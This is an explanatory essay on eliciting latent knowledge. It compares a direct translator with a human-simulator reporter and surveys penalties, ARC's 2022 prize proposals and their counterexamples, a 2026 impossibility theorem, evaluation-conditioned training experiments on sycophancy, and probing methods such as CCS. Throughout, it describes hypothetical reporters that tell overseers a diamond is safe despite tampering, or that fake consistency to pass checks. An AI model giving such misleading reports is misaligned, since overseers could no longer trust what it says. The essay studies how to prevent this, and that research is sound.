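length of W, given W′

The words "given W′" matter because the two world-models describe the same world. The models should give similar probabilities to ordinary observations, which rules out most candidates for W. If only one candidate in 2ᵏ passes this check, specifying W takes k fewer bits. The reduction in practice is unclear because Christiano had no definition of how closely the two models should agree.

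W′ and c together mostly imply W. Applying c to the predictor's probabilities for its own histories gives probabilities for human histories, which should differ from those in W only where people are ignorant or mistaken. Choosing c is therefore an indirect way of choosing W, and Christiano suspected that it takes a longer description than specifying W directly. People may acquire their world-model by something like a search for simple models that fit their experience. If so, a coding scheme that gives short descriptions to simple models is close to ideal for W, and there is no particular reason to expect a description that goes through an unfamiliar model and a map to be as short.

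This undercuts the original intuition that a translator is much smaller because it can leave out the human model. Anyone with W′, c and a list of the ways people go wrong can reconstruct W, so with ideal compression the simulator could be longer than the translator by little more than the length of that list. But trained networks don't compress ideally. A simulator has to hold the human model in a form it can use immediately, and may not have time to unpack it from W′ and c for every question. The translator's size advantage could therefore be larger in practice than in theory.

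Christiano called the whole argument shaky and saw two ways it might fail. First, a system that also needs to predict people has to specify W anyway, and specifying c first might narrow down W enough to offset the complexity c adds. Second, once W and W′ are both fixed, so few candidates for c might fit them that picking one adds little complexity, though he thought this a bit implausible. He wanted to work through specific examples before trusting the abstract comparison.

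### A predictor with simple rules

The appendices to the report by Christiano and colleagues give such an example, set in the Game of Life, an artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

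The predictor has learned these rules and represents the world cell by cell. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid and discards the histories that don't fit the observations. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with objects. A type A object has a count of 4 and stays in place, while a type D object has a count of 5 and moves diagonally. They call confusing regions "active". At each step, an active region has a 10% chance of becoming still, a 5% chance of turning into an A and a 2% chance of sending out a D.

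Suppose someone asks how probable it is that a D is at a given place and time. The translator looks up the arrangement of cells that makes up a D, checks each of the predictor's histories for it, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator turns each history into block counts, works out which objects a person would infer from those counts, and reports the probability the person would assign to a D, averaged over the histories.

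The translator mainly has to store a table of cell patterns. At one bit per cell, a D that fits in a 3 by 3 square takes 9 bits, while an object that fills a 10,000 by 10,000 square would take 100 million. The simulator has to store the rules by which objects behave, and these need not mention cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that the length of these rules grows more slowly than the number of cells. If so, as objects get larger, the translator's table eventually becomes longer than the simulator's rules.

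The same is true of running time. The translator has to check every cell in the pattern to recognize an object. The simulator works with counts, and Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a world of larger objects would also observe that world in coarser blocks, so the simulator's work would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

The example shows that the counterexample is coherent in a world where nobody can dispute the right translation. But the result depends on the assumptions about growth. A large pattern needs one bit per cell only if it has no regularity. If the object is one small part repeated many times, the translator can instead store a short program that generates the pattern.

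A predictor's size can mean the length of its rules or the number of its variables. The rules of this one fit in a sentence, but it has a variable for every cell at every step. A translator for it could easily be longer than the rules. A realistic predictor would be somewhat less compact, because it also needs probabilities for the world's initial state. If the world contains people, those probabilities have to cover the arrangements of cells that make up people, including everything the predictor represents about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added length solves the problem for translation, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

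### Penalizing time instead of length

If length favors the wrong reporter, developers could penalize running time. A simulator has to do inference in the whole human model to answer even one question, while a translator might only have to look something up. One objection is that looking things up also takes longer in a larger predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where almost any question might involve so many of them that even a trivial operation on each would be slow.

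That would be enough for a counterexample if the simulator always took the same time, but its running time can vary. It does the best inference it can, which may require considering a huge number of explanations for what is on the screen. The predictor has already done its own inference to forecast the video, and the translator can reuse the results. Suppose a thief puts the diamond in one of a thousand identical boxes and spends an hour shuffling them in view of the camera. A simulator has to follow the boxes through the whole recording. If the predictor has kept track of the diamond, a translator can read off the diamond's position. A larger predictor does more inference, so the work a translator can avoid may grow along with the work of looking things up.

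Christiano and colleagues reply that the inference needed in training may not be hard enough for this to matter. Following the boxes is tedious, but it takes the simulator a fixed amount of work regardless of the predictor's size, so translation would again be slower for a sufficiently large predictor. Some problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are much harder, and no simulator could solve all of them. But the predictor couldn't decrypt the message either, so a translator would have no result to reuse.

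The translator gains only from problems that are hard to solve from the footage but that the predictor has solved to make its forecast. People must also know the answers, or there would be no labels. Such problems can arise when the person operating the vault tries to fool the observers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator knows which one they exploited, but a simulator that starts from the footage may have to check all hundred.

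Checking a hundred possibilities is little work for a computer, so the data would need to include far harder cases. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would devise such cases, but they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about length.

If developers penalize only time, the fastest reporter may be a table that lists every training question with its answer, which is useless for new questions. To exclude such a table, they have to penalize length as well. The translator then has to save enough time to make up for its extra bits, and it has to use fewer extra bits than any other way of speeding up the simulator by the same amount.

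Some invented numbers show how the penalty could fail to favor the translator. Suppose the translator is a million bits longer than a simulator but saves a billion steps per question, and the penalty treats one bit as equal to 500 steps. The translator has the lower penalty because it saves 1,000 steps for every extra bit. Now suppose a shortcut in the human model adds only 10,000 bits to the simulator and saves 900 million steps. The translator is still 990,000 bits longer than this faster simulator but saves only 100 million more steps, or about 100 per extra bit, so the faster simulator has the lower penalty.

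### Predictors that already model people

A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already contains something like a model of humans. For example, to predict what a guard will say after watching a recording, it needs to represent how guards interpret recordings. A simulator attached to the predictor can reuse this part, so it doesn't need the complete human model that the comparisons so far have counted against it. It only has to specify where to find the prediction of what a person would write when asked to label the video.

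The translator doesn't save bits this way. It has to define human words in terms of the predictor's variables, even though the predictor's model of people already contains the information about how people use those words. In an example Christiano gave with made-up figures, the predictor takes a trillion bits, a simulator that predicts human answers adds 1,000, and a translator adds 10,000. With these figures, the simulator already needs fewer bits than the translator, so the argument doesn't depend on translation getting harder as predictors grow.

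Christiano and colleagues reject keeping the predictor's knowledge of people away from the reporter as a solution, because the reporter could still build its own human model, which might still be shorter than a translator. For the same reason, they prefer the version of the argument in which the simulator can't reuse any of the predictor's knowledge of people. That version makes fewer assumptions and applies to a predictor for any subject, including one that never has to predict a person.

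Language models are an extreme case because the text they learn to predict is mostly written by people. This makes a simulator easy to build, since the model already has much of what it needs. A translator might be easy to build too, because the text uses human concepts throughout, and a model that predicts it well may have variables that closely match those concepts. Getting better at predicting people could therefore make both easier to build, and we can't tell from this argument which would benefit more.

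### Where the costs would cross

Whether a translator stays shorter than a simulator depends on how fast the translator grows with the predictor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a simulator takes 10⁸ bits however large the predictor is, while a translator takes 10⁶ bits, a hundredth as many, for a predictor with 10⁹ parameters. The table shows how the translator's length changes as the predictor grows, under four assumptions.

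| As the predictor grows tenfold, the translator's cost | At 10⁹ parameters | At 10¹¹ | At 10¹³ | At 10¹⁵ | Reaches 10⁸ bits at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | Never |
| Rises by 10⁶ bits | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁰⁸ parameters |
| Doubles | 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | About 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters |
| Also grows tenfold | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹¹ parameters |

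The third row comes from asking how many doublings make a factor of 100. The answer is about 6.64, so the predictor has to grow by a factor of 10^6.64, or roughly 4.4 million. More generally, if the translator's cost is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power α, the two costs are equal at

N = 10⁹ × 100^(1/α)

Proportional growth means α = 1, and doubling with each tenfold increase means α ≈ 0.3.

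The second row shows what we might expect if growth only added layers of the physical kind, each with its own set of rules. The translator's work still has no upper bound, but it would exceed the simulator's only for a predictor with far more parameters than there are atoms in the observable universe. So translation could become arbitrarily long in principle without ever taking more work than simulation for any predictor that somebody could build.

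The starting bit counts also matter, particularly when growth is slow. If the translator started at 10⁷ bits instead of 10⁶, the crossing would fall from 10¹¹ parameters to 10¹⁰ with proportional growth, and from about 4 × 10¹⁵ to about 2 × 10¹² with doubling. If the simulator could reuse the predictor's model of people and needed only 1,000 bits, it would need fewer bits than the translator in every cell of the table.

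The amount of computation the simulator needs also stays constant only as long as the people who provide the labels stay the same. If AI assistants teach them new concepts, the simulator has to reproduce their improved understanding, which takes more computation. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this increase would keep pace with the predictor's growth. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does.

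The number of parameters is only a rough proxy for what makes translation difficult. If a predictor grows because it learns more chemistry, the rule for locating a diamond may not change. The rate at which difficulty grows with size could differ between questions, and it could be negative for some if larger models represent familiar concepts more cleanly. The argument gives no value for α, so measurements on real models are needed to determine whether translation would become harder than imitation at a size that anyone will reach.

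### Long, slow or hard to find

A translator may be long to specify, slow to run or hard for training to find, and any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a predictor stores the diamond's position in encrypted form, with a key of 256 bits. A translator that includes the key is only 256 bits longer than it would otherwise be, and it runs quickly. But training would be very unlikely to find it, because a key with half its bits right gives answers no better than a random key does, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. A translator that tries every key is short enough for a programmer to write in a few lines, but it might need 2²⁵⁶ attempts. (The case is artificial, since a predictor that uses the position must be able to decrypt it, and a reporter might copy the method.)

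A long translator, by contrast, can be fast and fairly easy to learn. One made of a million separate definitions, like a dictionary, takes a lot of storage, but it uses only a few entries for each question, and training could add the entries one at a time. Length does affect how many labels the translator needs, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Unless something else narrowed the options, choosing among all the translators of 10⁶ bits would take at least a million labels, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

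But an entry that matters only when someone has faked the feed perfectly would never affect an answer in training, so no number of labels could correct it.

Christiano and colleagues worry mainly about what training finds. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that a direct translation exists, and the worry is only that a search will find the human simulator instead. Length and running time matter here only because a training method may favor short or fast reporters.

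A result about one penalty therefore doesn't automatically apply to a method that uses another. For example, a network with many small parameters can have a low sum of squared parameters but still take many bits to describe. A translator that takes more bits to describe than a model that reasons directly in human terms might therefore have a lower sum of squares, or the reverse.

The practical consequences differ too. A translator that takes an hour per answer is too slow for searching through millions of plans, but the owner of the vault could still run it on the plan they are about to carry out. A translator that needs a lot of storage may just cost more money. But if training produces the simulator instead, the owner has no translator to run.

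## Making training prefer translation to imitation

Labels alone can't separate the direct translator from the imitator, and penalties on length or time may favor the imitator. Developers who want the translator therefore need another way to make training settle on it. Researchers have tried richer training data, penalties on how a reporter gets its answers, and descriptions of whoever judges those answers.

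### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues search for a method by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people who label the data might reason. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can object that the case is inconsistent, or ask for more detail and argue that training would find the right reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

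The vault example was one such round. The builder's strategy was to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. In the test case, the predictor and the person had different Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator.

A test case only has to be possible, so a strategy that would work on every existing network can lose to one coherent story about a network that nobody has trained. Christiano and colleagues accept this harsh standard because they fear that a method developed on weaker systems could fail soon after AI overtakes people, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. The game is also fast, because players can rule out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They rarely spell out every detail, and they accept a loose argument, as mathematicians accept an informal proof, if somebody could fill in the gaps.

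They hoped the game would end with either a strategy that nobody could break or a test case so hard to solve that it undermined the intuition that the problem is solvable. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Better labels

A simulator can match the labels because they record only what a person could work out from the footage and the actions. One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then reports what really happened.

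If the camera software has a hundred flaws, the operator might think of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploit flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while a direct translator gives the right one if the predictor has detected the trick.

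The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. It does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, so it checks all hundred flaws and finds number 9. It misses tampering only where the predictor also misses it, and the translator is wrong in those cases too. The training set therefore no longer contains an example that favors the translator. Later the vault's AI comes up with an attack that corrupts the camera's memory under innocuous-looking conditions, using a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. Even the most thorough inference in the human net can't reveal this, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

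The next step is to use AI assistants to extend what people understand. The assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and the operator could then use attacks that no unaided person would think of. Several proposals aim to keep such assistants trustworthy by training them only on tasks that break down into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, because they think the strategy fails even if the assistants are trustworthy.

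Their counterexample depends on how much computation it takes to acquire knowledge. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net, whereas people and their assistants extend the human one through changes that somebody can understand. There is no particular reason the two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. If explaining takes much more computation than predicting, as it may for protein folding, the assistants might need far more than the predictor itself to teach people everything it represents. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little computation to training, since developers would otherwise be tempted to build an unsafe system that needs less. Within that limit, the human net improves but remains incomplete. A simulator that uses the improved net fits all the labels but fails on any attack that exploits what the net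 still lacks.

Imitative generalization is based on the idea that if gradient descent learns better than people do, people could use it to improve their own world-model. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* says this matters because a model can more easily deceive overseers who lack some of its knowledge, by proposing plans that look good but have bad consequences.

The method searches through many possible changes to the human Bayes net. A network learns to predict how a person with AI assistance would forecast the videos after adopting a given change. The search then picks the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. People adopt that change, use it to operate the vault, and label what happens.

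Ideally, the winning change would add a better account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best might have no variable for either, and people who adopted it could then predict the footage without being able to say what had happened to the diamond. The net might also keep the words but change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

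Christiano and colleagues think people could still make progress at this point. They compare the situation to one in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the result into video. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. But people could watch themselves walking around in the video and trace which parts of the simulation were responsible. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it, and that might take only a few years.

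A builder still has to explain how to recognize the right correspondence for any net the breaker proposes. Otherwise, people are again searching for a reporter for a net that predicts well, and a naive search may return a simulator.

### Penalties on how a reporter gets its answers

Some simulator gets a perfect score on each of these data sets, so developers have to judge reporters by more than their answers. One clue is which part of the predictor a reporter uses. A simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator needs the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

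Developers could let the reporter choose which activations to read, then penalize it for all the computation that produced them. The penalty would also have to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the computation itself without penalty.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. A translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed that the screen rips, because a viewer couldn't detect the theft before then.

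The breaker's counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the thief controls the camera, no viewer will believe a theft happened, though it may still be uncertain whether one will. A reporter can save computation by stopping once it establishes that either the diamond will be there or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favor it, and the reporter will call the diamond safe while the thief is still deciding whether to take it.

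Another difference is that a translator fits only one predictor, much as a dictionary fits only one language. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and in a different predictor those variables would stand for something else. A simulator needs only the variables that hold the video, so it goes on giving sensible answers when everything else about the predictor changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty of the form

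log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

There is a reason for this beyond excluding simulators. The human model and the map between the two models together contain a lot of information about the predictor, so the translator's parameters could also help specify the predictor. The predictor and translator together might then take fewer parameters than the predictor and a simulator, even if the translator alone takes more than the simulator. Nobody can count all possible predictors, but gradient descent can look for a simpler one that the reporter also works with, and the penalty can depend on how much simpler it is.

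A simulator can get around this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. It stores a description of the intended predictor and, before each answer, compares a random piece of that description with the attached predictor. It answers as a person would if the piece matches, and with nonsense otherwise. The simulator therefore works with exactly one predictor and incurs the lowest possible penalty. The description needs few parameters if the predictor's rules are as short as those of the Game of Life.

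### Comparing answers across situations

A simulator gives the answer that would convince a person who saw the video, regardless of its answers about other videos. Developers might catch it by looking for strange patterns across many answers.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over some set of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that everything looks normal, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access the same memory location, which looks innocuous but can corrupt nearby memory and is the beginning of an attack on the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism and assigns a 49% probability to tampering when the step is present. People can see the step but don't understand what it does, so their estimate stays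 at 1%.

When a plan includes this step, about half of the predicted videos show a safe diamond. A person who sees one of those videos thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely, and that either alone would explain the picture. The table shows how often each reporter answers that these events happened, across all plans that include the step.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
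|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together. This pattern comes from reasoning backward from the video, where one explanation makes the other unnecessary, rather than from a fact about the vault. Developers could penalize the pattern without knowing how the attack works, as long as they noticed that the step makes the diamond look safe far more often than they expected.

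Complexity theory gives some reason for hope. A single prover trying to persuade a weak verifier can work out the most convincing thing to say. Two provers who can't communicate have a much harder task, because each one's answers must be consistent with the other's, whatever the verifier asks. In general, they can't work out such answers even in exponential time. If checks across inputs put a simulator in a similar position, answering honestly might be the easiest way to pass.

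But a reporter might also learn to fake consistency. It could start from the simulator's probabilities, search for pairs of events that are suspiciously correlated, and adjust its answers to cancel the correlation without changing the predicted footage. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on many inputs. But a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human net, a model twice the size of the human net could identify many human errors with negligible extra computation. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this argument conclusive, and think some consistency check may still give translation a large advantage.

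Christiano and colleagues were most excited at the time about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. If the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between them, that connection explains why a translator's answers agree. A simulator's answers agree because it searches for explanations in which they do. Christiano and colleagues couldn't yet turn this idea into a penalty because they had no precise definition of a reason for consistency.

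### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the organizers had listed so far. The organizers then found a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals, so the prizes rewarded progress in the game rather than solutions. Most proposals explored approaches the organizers had also considered. The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter for being useful to a second model.

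Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might steal a diamond ten times, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up the first time and half as long each time after that, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, whereas a simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe after the tenth. Christiano had noticed the same kind of jump in the indirect map c*, and Marks's proposal would penalize it.

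It is hard to measure how much the world has changed between the two situations. The distance between the predictor's activations may be a poor measure, because the predictor might describe the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so a translator's answers would also change sharply. Developers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but the world itself isn't always smooth. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

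Abram Demski's proposal resembles the intervention tests that interpretability researchers use. The developers pick a question, such as where the diamond is, and an answer different from the reporter's current one, such as "in the robber's pack". They find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, rerun the later part of the predictor's computation, and ask the reporter other questions. People then judge whether the answers are consistent with each other.

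This works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, which may not be true. A predictor that keeps a list of statements might store a fact in a different place each time, depending on what it detected first. A reporter with access to the whole predictor can also cheat. In the breaker's version, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor, called the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the change the developers have in mind, and answers like a person imagining that change. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so a search for the smallest change will choose it. The answers will then be perfectly consistent with each other, because a simulated person produced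 them all.

Other winners wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors, and to penalize the difference between each reporter and the previous one. Translation may be the simplest option for the first predictor, and updating the translator slightly might then always incur a smaller penalty than switching to simulation. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting the world and gradually gives it more weight. The translator needs a new set of definitions as soon as the second method appears, and adding a simulator for that part may be easier. The reporter could end up translating some of the predictor's conclusions and simulating a person for the rest.

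A penalty that fails in the worst case may still help in practice. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters, using different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that has learned the wrong thing will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so a single reporter that reports tampering deserves more trust than a majority that doesn't. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for giving alarming answers or for differing from the others.

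### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A counterexample defeats one strategy or a group of similar ones, but the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, from June 2026, covers a much broader class. To prove it, they represent training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net that adds decision variables, which the AI chooses, and utility variables, which are the rewards it gets. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the AI has access to that variable when it decides.

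The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report that gives the temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃). Its decision D is the answer. The report doesn't mention sunshine, Y. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so there is an arrow from Y to each of them, but there is no arrow from Y to D. The developers see the same report as the AI and can't check an answer about sunshine against the actual weather, so there is no arrow from Y to the utility U either.

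The theorem uses these definitions:

- A variable is observable for a decision if there is an arrow from it to that decision. All others are latent.
- A distributional shift changes the probabilities of some variables. For example, reports from a hotter country might have an average temperature of 20°C instead of 10°C.
- A policy says how to answer given what the AI observes, and an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift.
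- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns one agent into another.
- A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

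An evaluator, E, rewards answers that match E's own best guess. According to the theorem, if E is right throughout training but wrong on at least one other distribution, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce a simulator of E.

The proof compares a reward for giving the most probable answer, given what the AI observes, with a reward for giving the answer E would give. The two answers are always the same during training, so the same policies are best for both rewards. An agent that maximizes the second reward on every distribution therefore gets as much reward in training as an honest agent. This makes it robustly capable there, so the strategy may produce it. On the distribution where E is wrong, the agent gives E's answer.

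Friedl and colleagues imagine that the wind gauge at the weather station jams and always shows "no wind". Suppose the AI has information about the fault and the evaluator doesn't. An honest agent would estimate the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is, while a simulator would answer that there is no wind. If the gauge worked throughout training, the two agents always gave the same answers during training.

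A more encouraging theorem in the same paper covers cases in which the AI's observations determine the right answer. The true model of the world then gives that answer a probability of 1. As an agent's performance approaches the best possible, its model approaches the true one. Once its model gives the right answer a probability above one half, the agent's best guess is correct. For such agents the honest answer is the true one, so developers who can reliably reward true answers also reward honest ones.

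Labeling mistakes that a model can learn to predict make simulating the labeler score better in training than answering honestly, but random mistakes needn't have this effect. Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to keep predictable mistakes out of the data. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is sure another is better, train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. They thought enough care might reduce errors to one in a billion labels.

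The main theorem depends heavily on indifference, the assumption that a strategy may produce any robustly capable agent. The proof establishes only that the simulator is such an agent, so the strategy may produce it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of the penalties above that distinguish translators from simulators. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

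A strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would also be consistent with the theorem. The definition of indifference refers to what the developers know, so even a strategy that always produced honest agents could count as indifferent until somebody showed that it always did.

Friedl and colleagues also leave ontology mismatch aside. If a predictor had no variable for sunshine, their definition of honesty wouldn't determine what its answer should be, and they acknowledge that it's unclear what an honest answer would mean in that case.

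### Describing the evaluator to the model

Some contestants in 2022 wanted to train a model on the judgements of a sequence of evaluators, H(1) to H(N), each more careful than the last. The model might then extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that it might instead learn to imitate some H(M), an evaluator better than any in the training data but still possible to fool.

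Developers could prevent this by tagging each judgement with its evaluator's number. The model would then have to reproduce the early evaluators' mistakes too, so imitating H(M) throughout would fit the data badly. But the model might learn what sort of judgements go with each number, and it could behave badly when given a number that never occurs in real data.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with descriptions in place of numbers. During training, each prompt includes a label that describes the evaluator, including any biases. When the model is in use, the label describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model has latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would approve of, and that the label brings it out.

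In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses to 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each pair taking opposite sides of an issue. It wrote from four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on these responses, each labeled with its perspective. They then changed the label to "unbiased" and tested the model on 1,350 new pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the Llama model treated both sides equally.

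The second experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for approving it. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. The label gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so it ranged from 33% to 100% in training. In the test, the label was 0%.

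Both experiments had two comparison groups. One model trained on the same task without labels, and another with labels assigned at random.

| Measure | Before training | No labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed responses | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums approved (false-positive rate) | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

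Since random labels didn't help, the improvement must have come from the labels' content, not the extra text. In the political experiment, correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in training on slanted responses. The grader is closely related to the model that wrote those responses, so it may have favored a familiar style, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. The average for the sums combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label with three in which it remained sycophantic.

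The arithmetic task was also much easier than eliciting latent knowledge. For labels below 67%, s is less than 1, so the model already earned more by correcting a wrong sum than by approving it. Half of the training examples had such labels, and at the label of 0% the model only had to keep correcting wrong sums. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions at s = 0.25, a level of suggestibility held out from training. This kind of selection would be impossible for questions without known answers.

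Harris and colleagues discuss an objection much like the one from 2022. A model might use the label only as a clue to which real evaluation process produced the data, and discount a description that fits no such process. They expect models to take such descriptions at face value to some extent, but are unsure. The objection applies to the vault because its owner would have to describe an evaluator who can see through every trick, and no such evaluator labeled the training data.

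## Training a translator on questions with known answers

Researchers who build translators for real networks mostly train them on questions with known answers, without the penalties that ARC's contestants proposed. They train the translator to produce those answers from a network's activations, then try it on other questions. They have to decide where in the network to read, how powerful to make the translator, and which questions to train it on.

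### Linear probes and the choice of layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, usually a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one fact from such a list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

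p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are the values that training adjusts, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, a researcher might run a model on thousands of statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", then adjust w and b until p is high for the true statements.

Linear probes take so little compute to train that researchers can train one for every layer. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio did this for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. In language models, the first layers stay close to the input words and the last ones prepare to predict the next word, so researchers often probe the layers in between.

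The best depth at which to read a model's activations differs between models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles had to name a word that the other model was keeping secret. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle succeeded nearly seven times as often with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network as with activations from halfway. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths tested was a quarter of the way through. A researcher who reads activations at only one depth could easily conclude that a model doesn't represent something when it does.

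### Contrast-Consistent Search

A probe trained on human labels can learn to reproduce the labelers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without using labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

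They write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. They then train a linear probe to minimize

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term is lower when one of the two probabilities is small. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05, and the probe's overall answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85. A consistent probe would have the same loss if true and false were swapped, so somebody has to decide whether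 a high number means "true" or "false".

Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers, which suggested that the probe was detecting something other than what the model was about to write.

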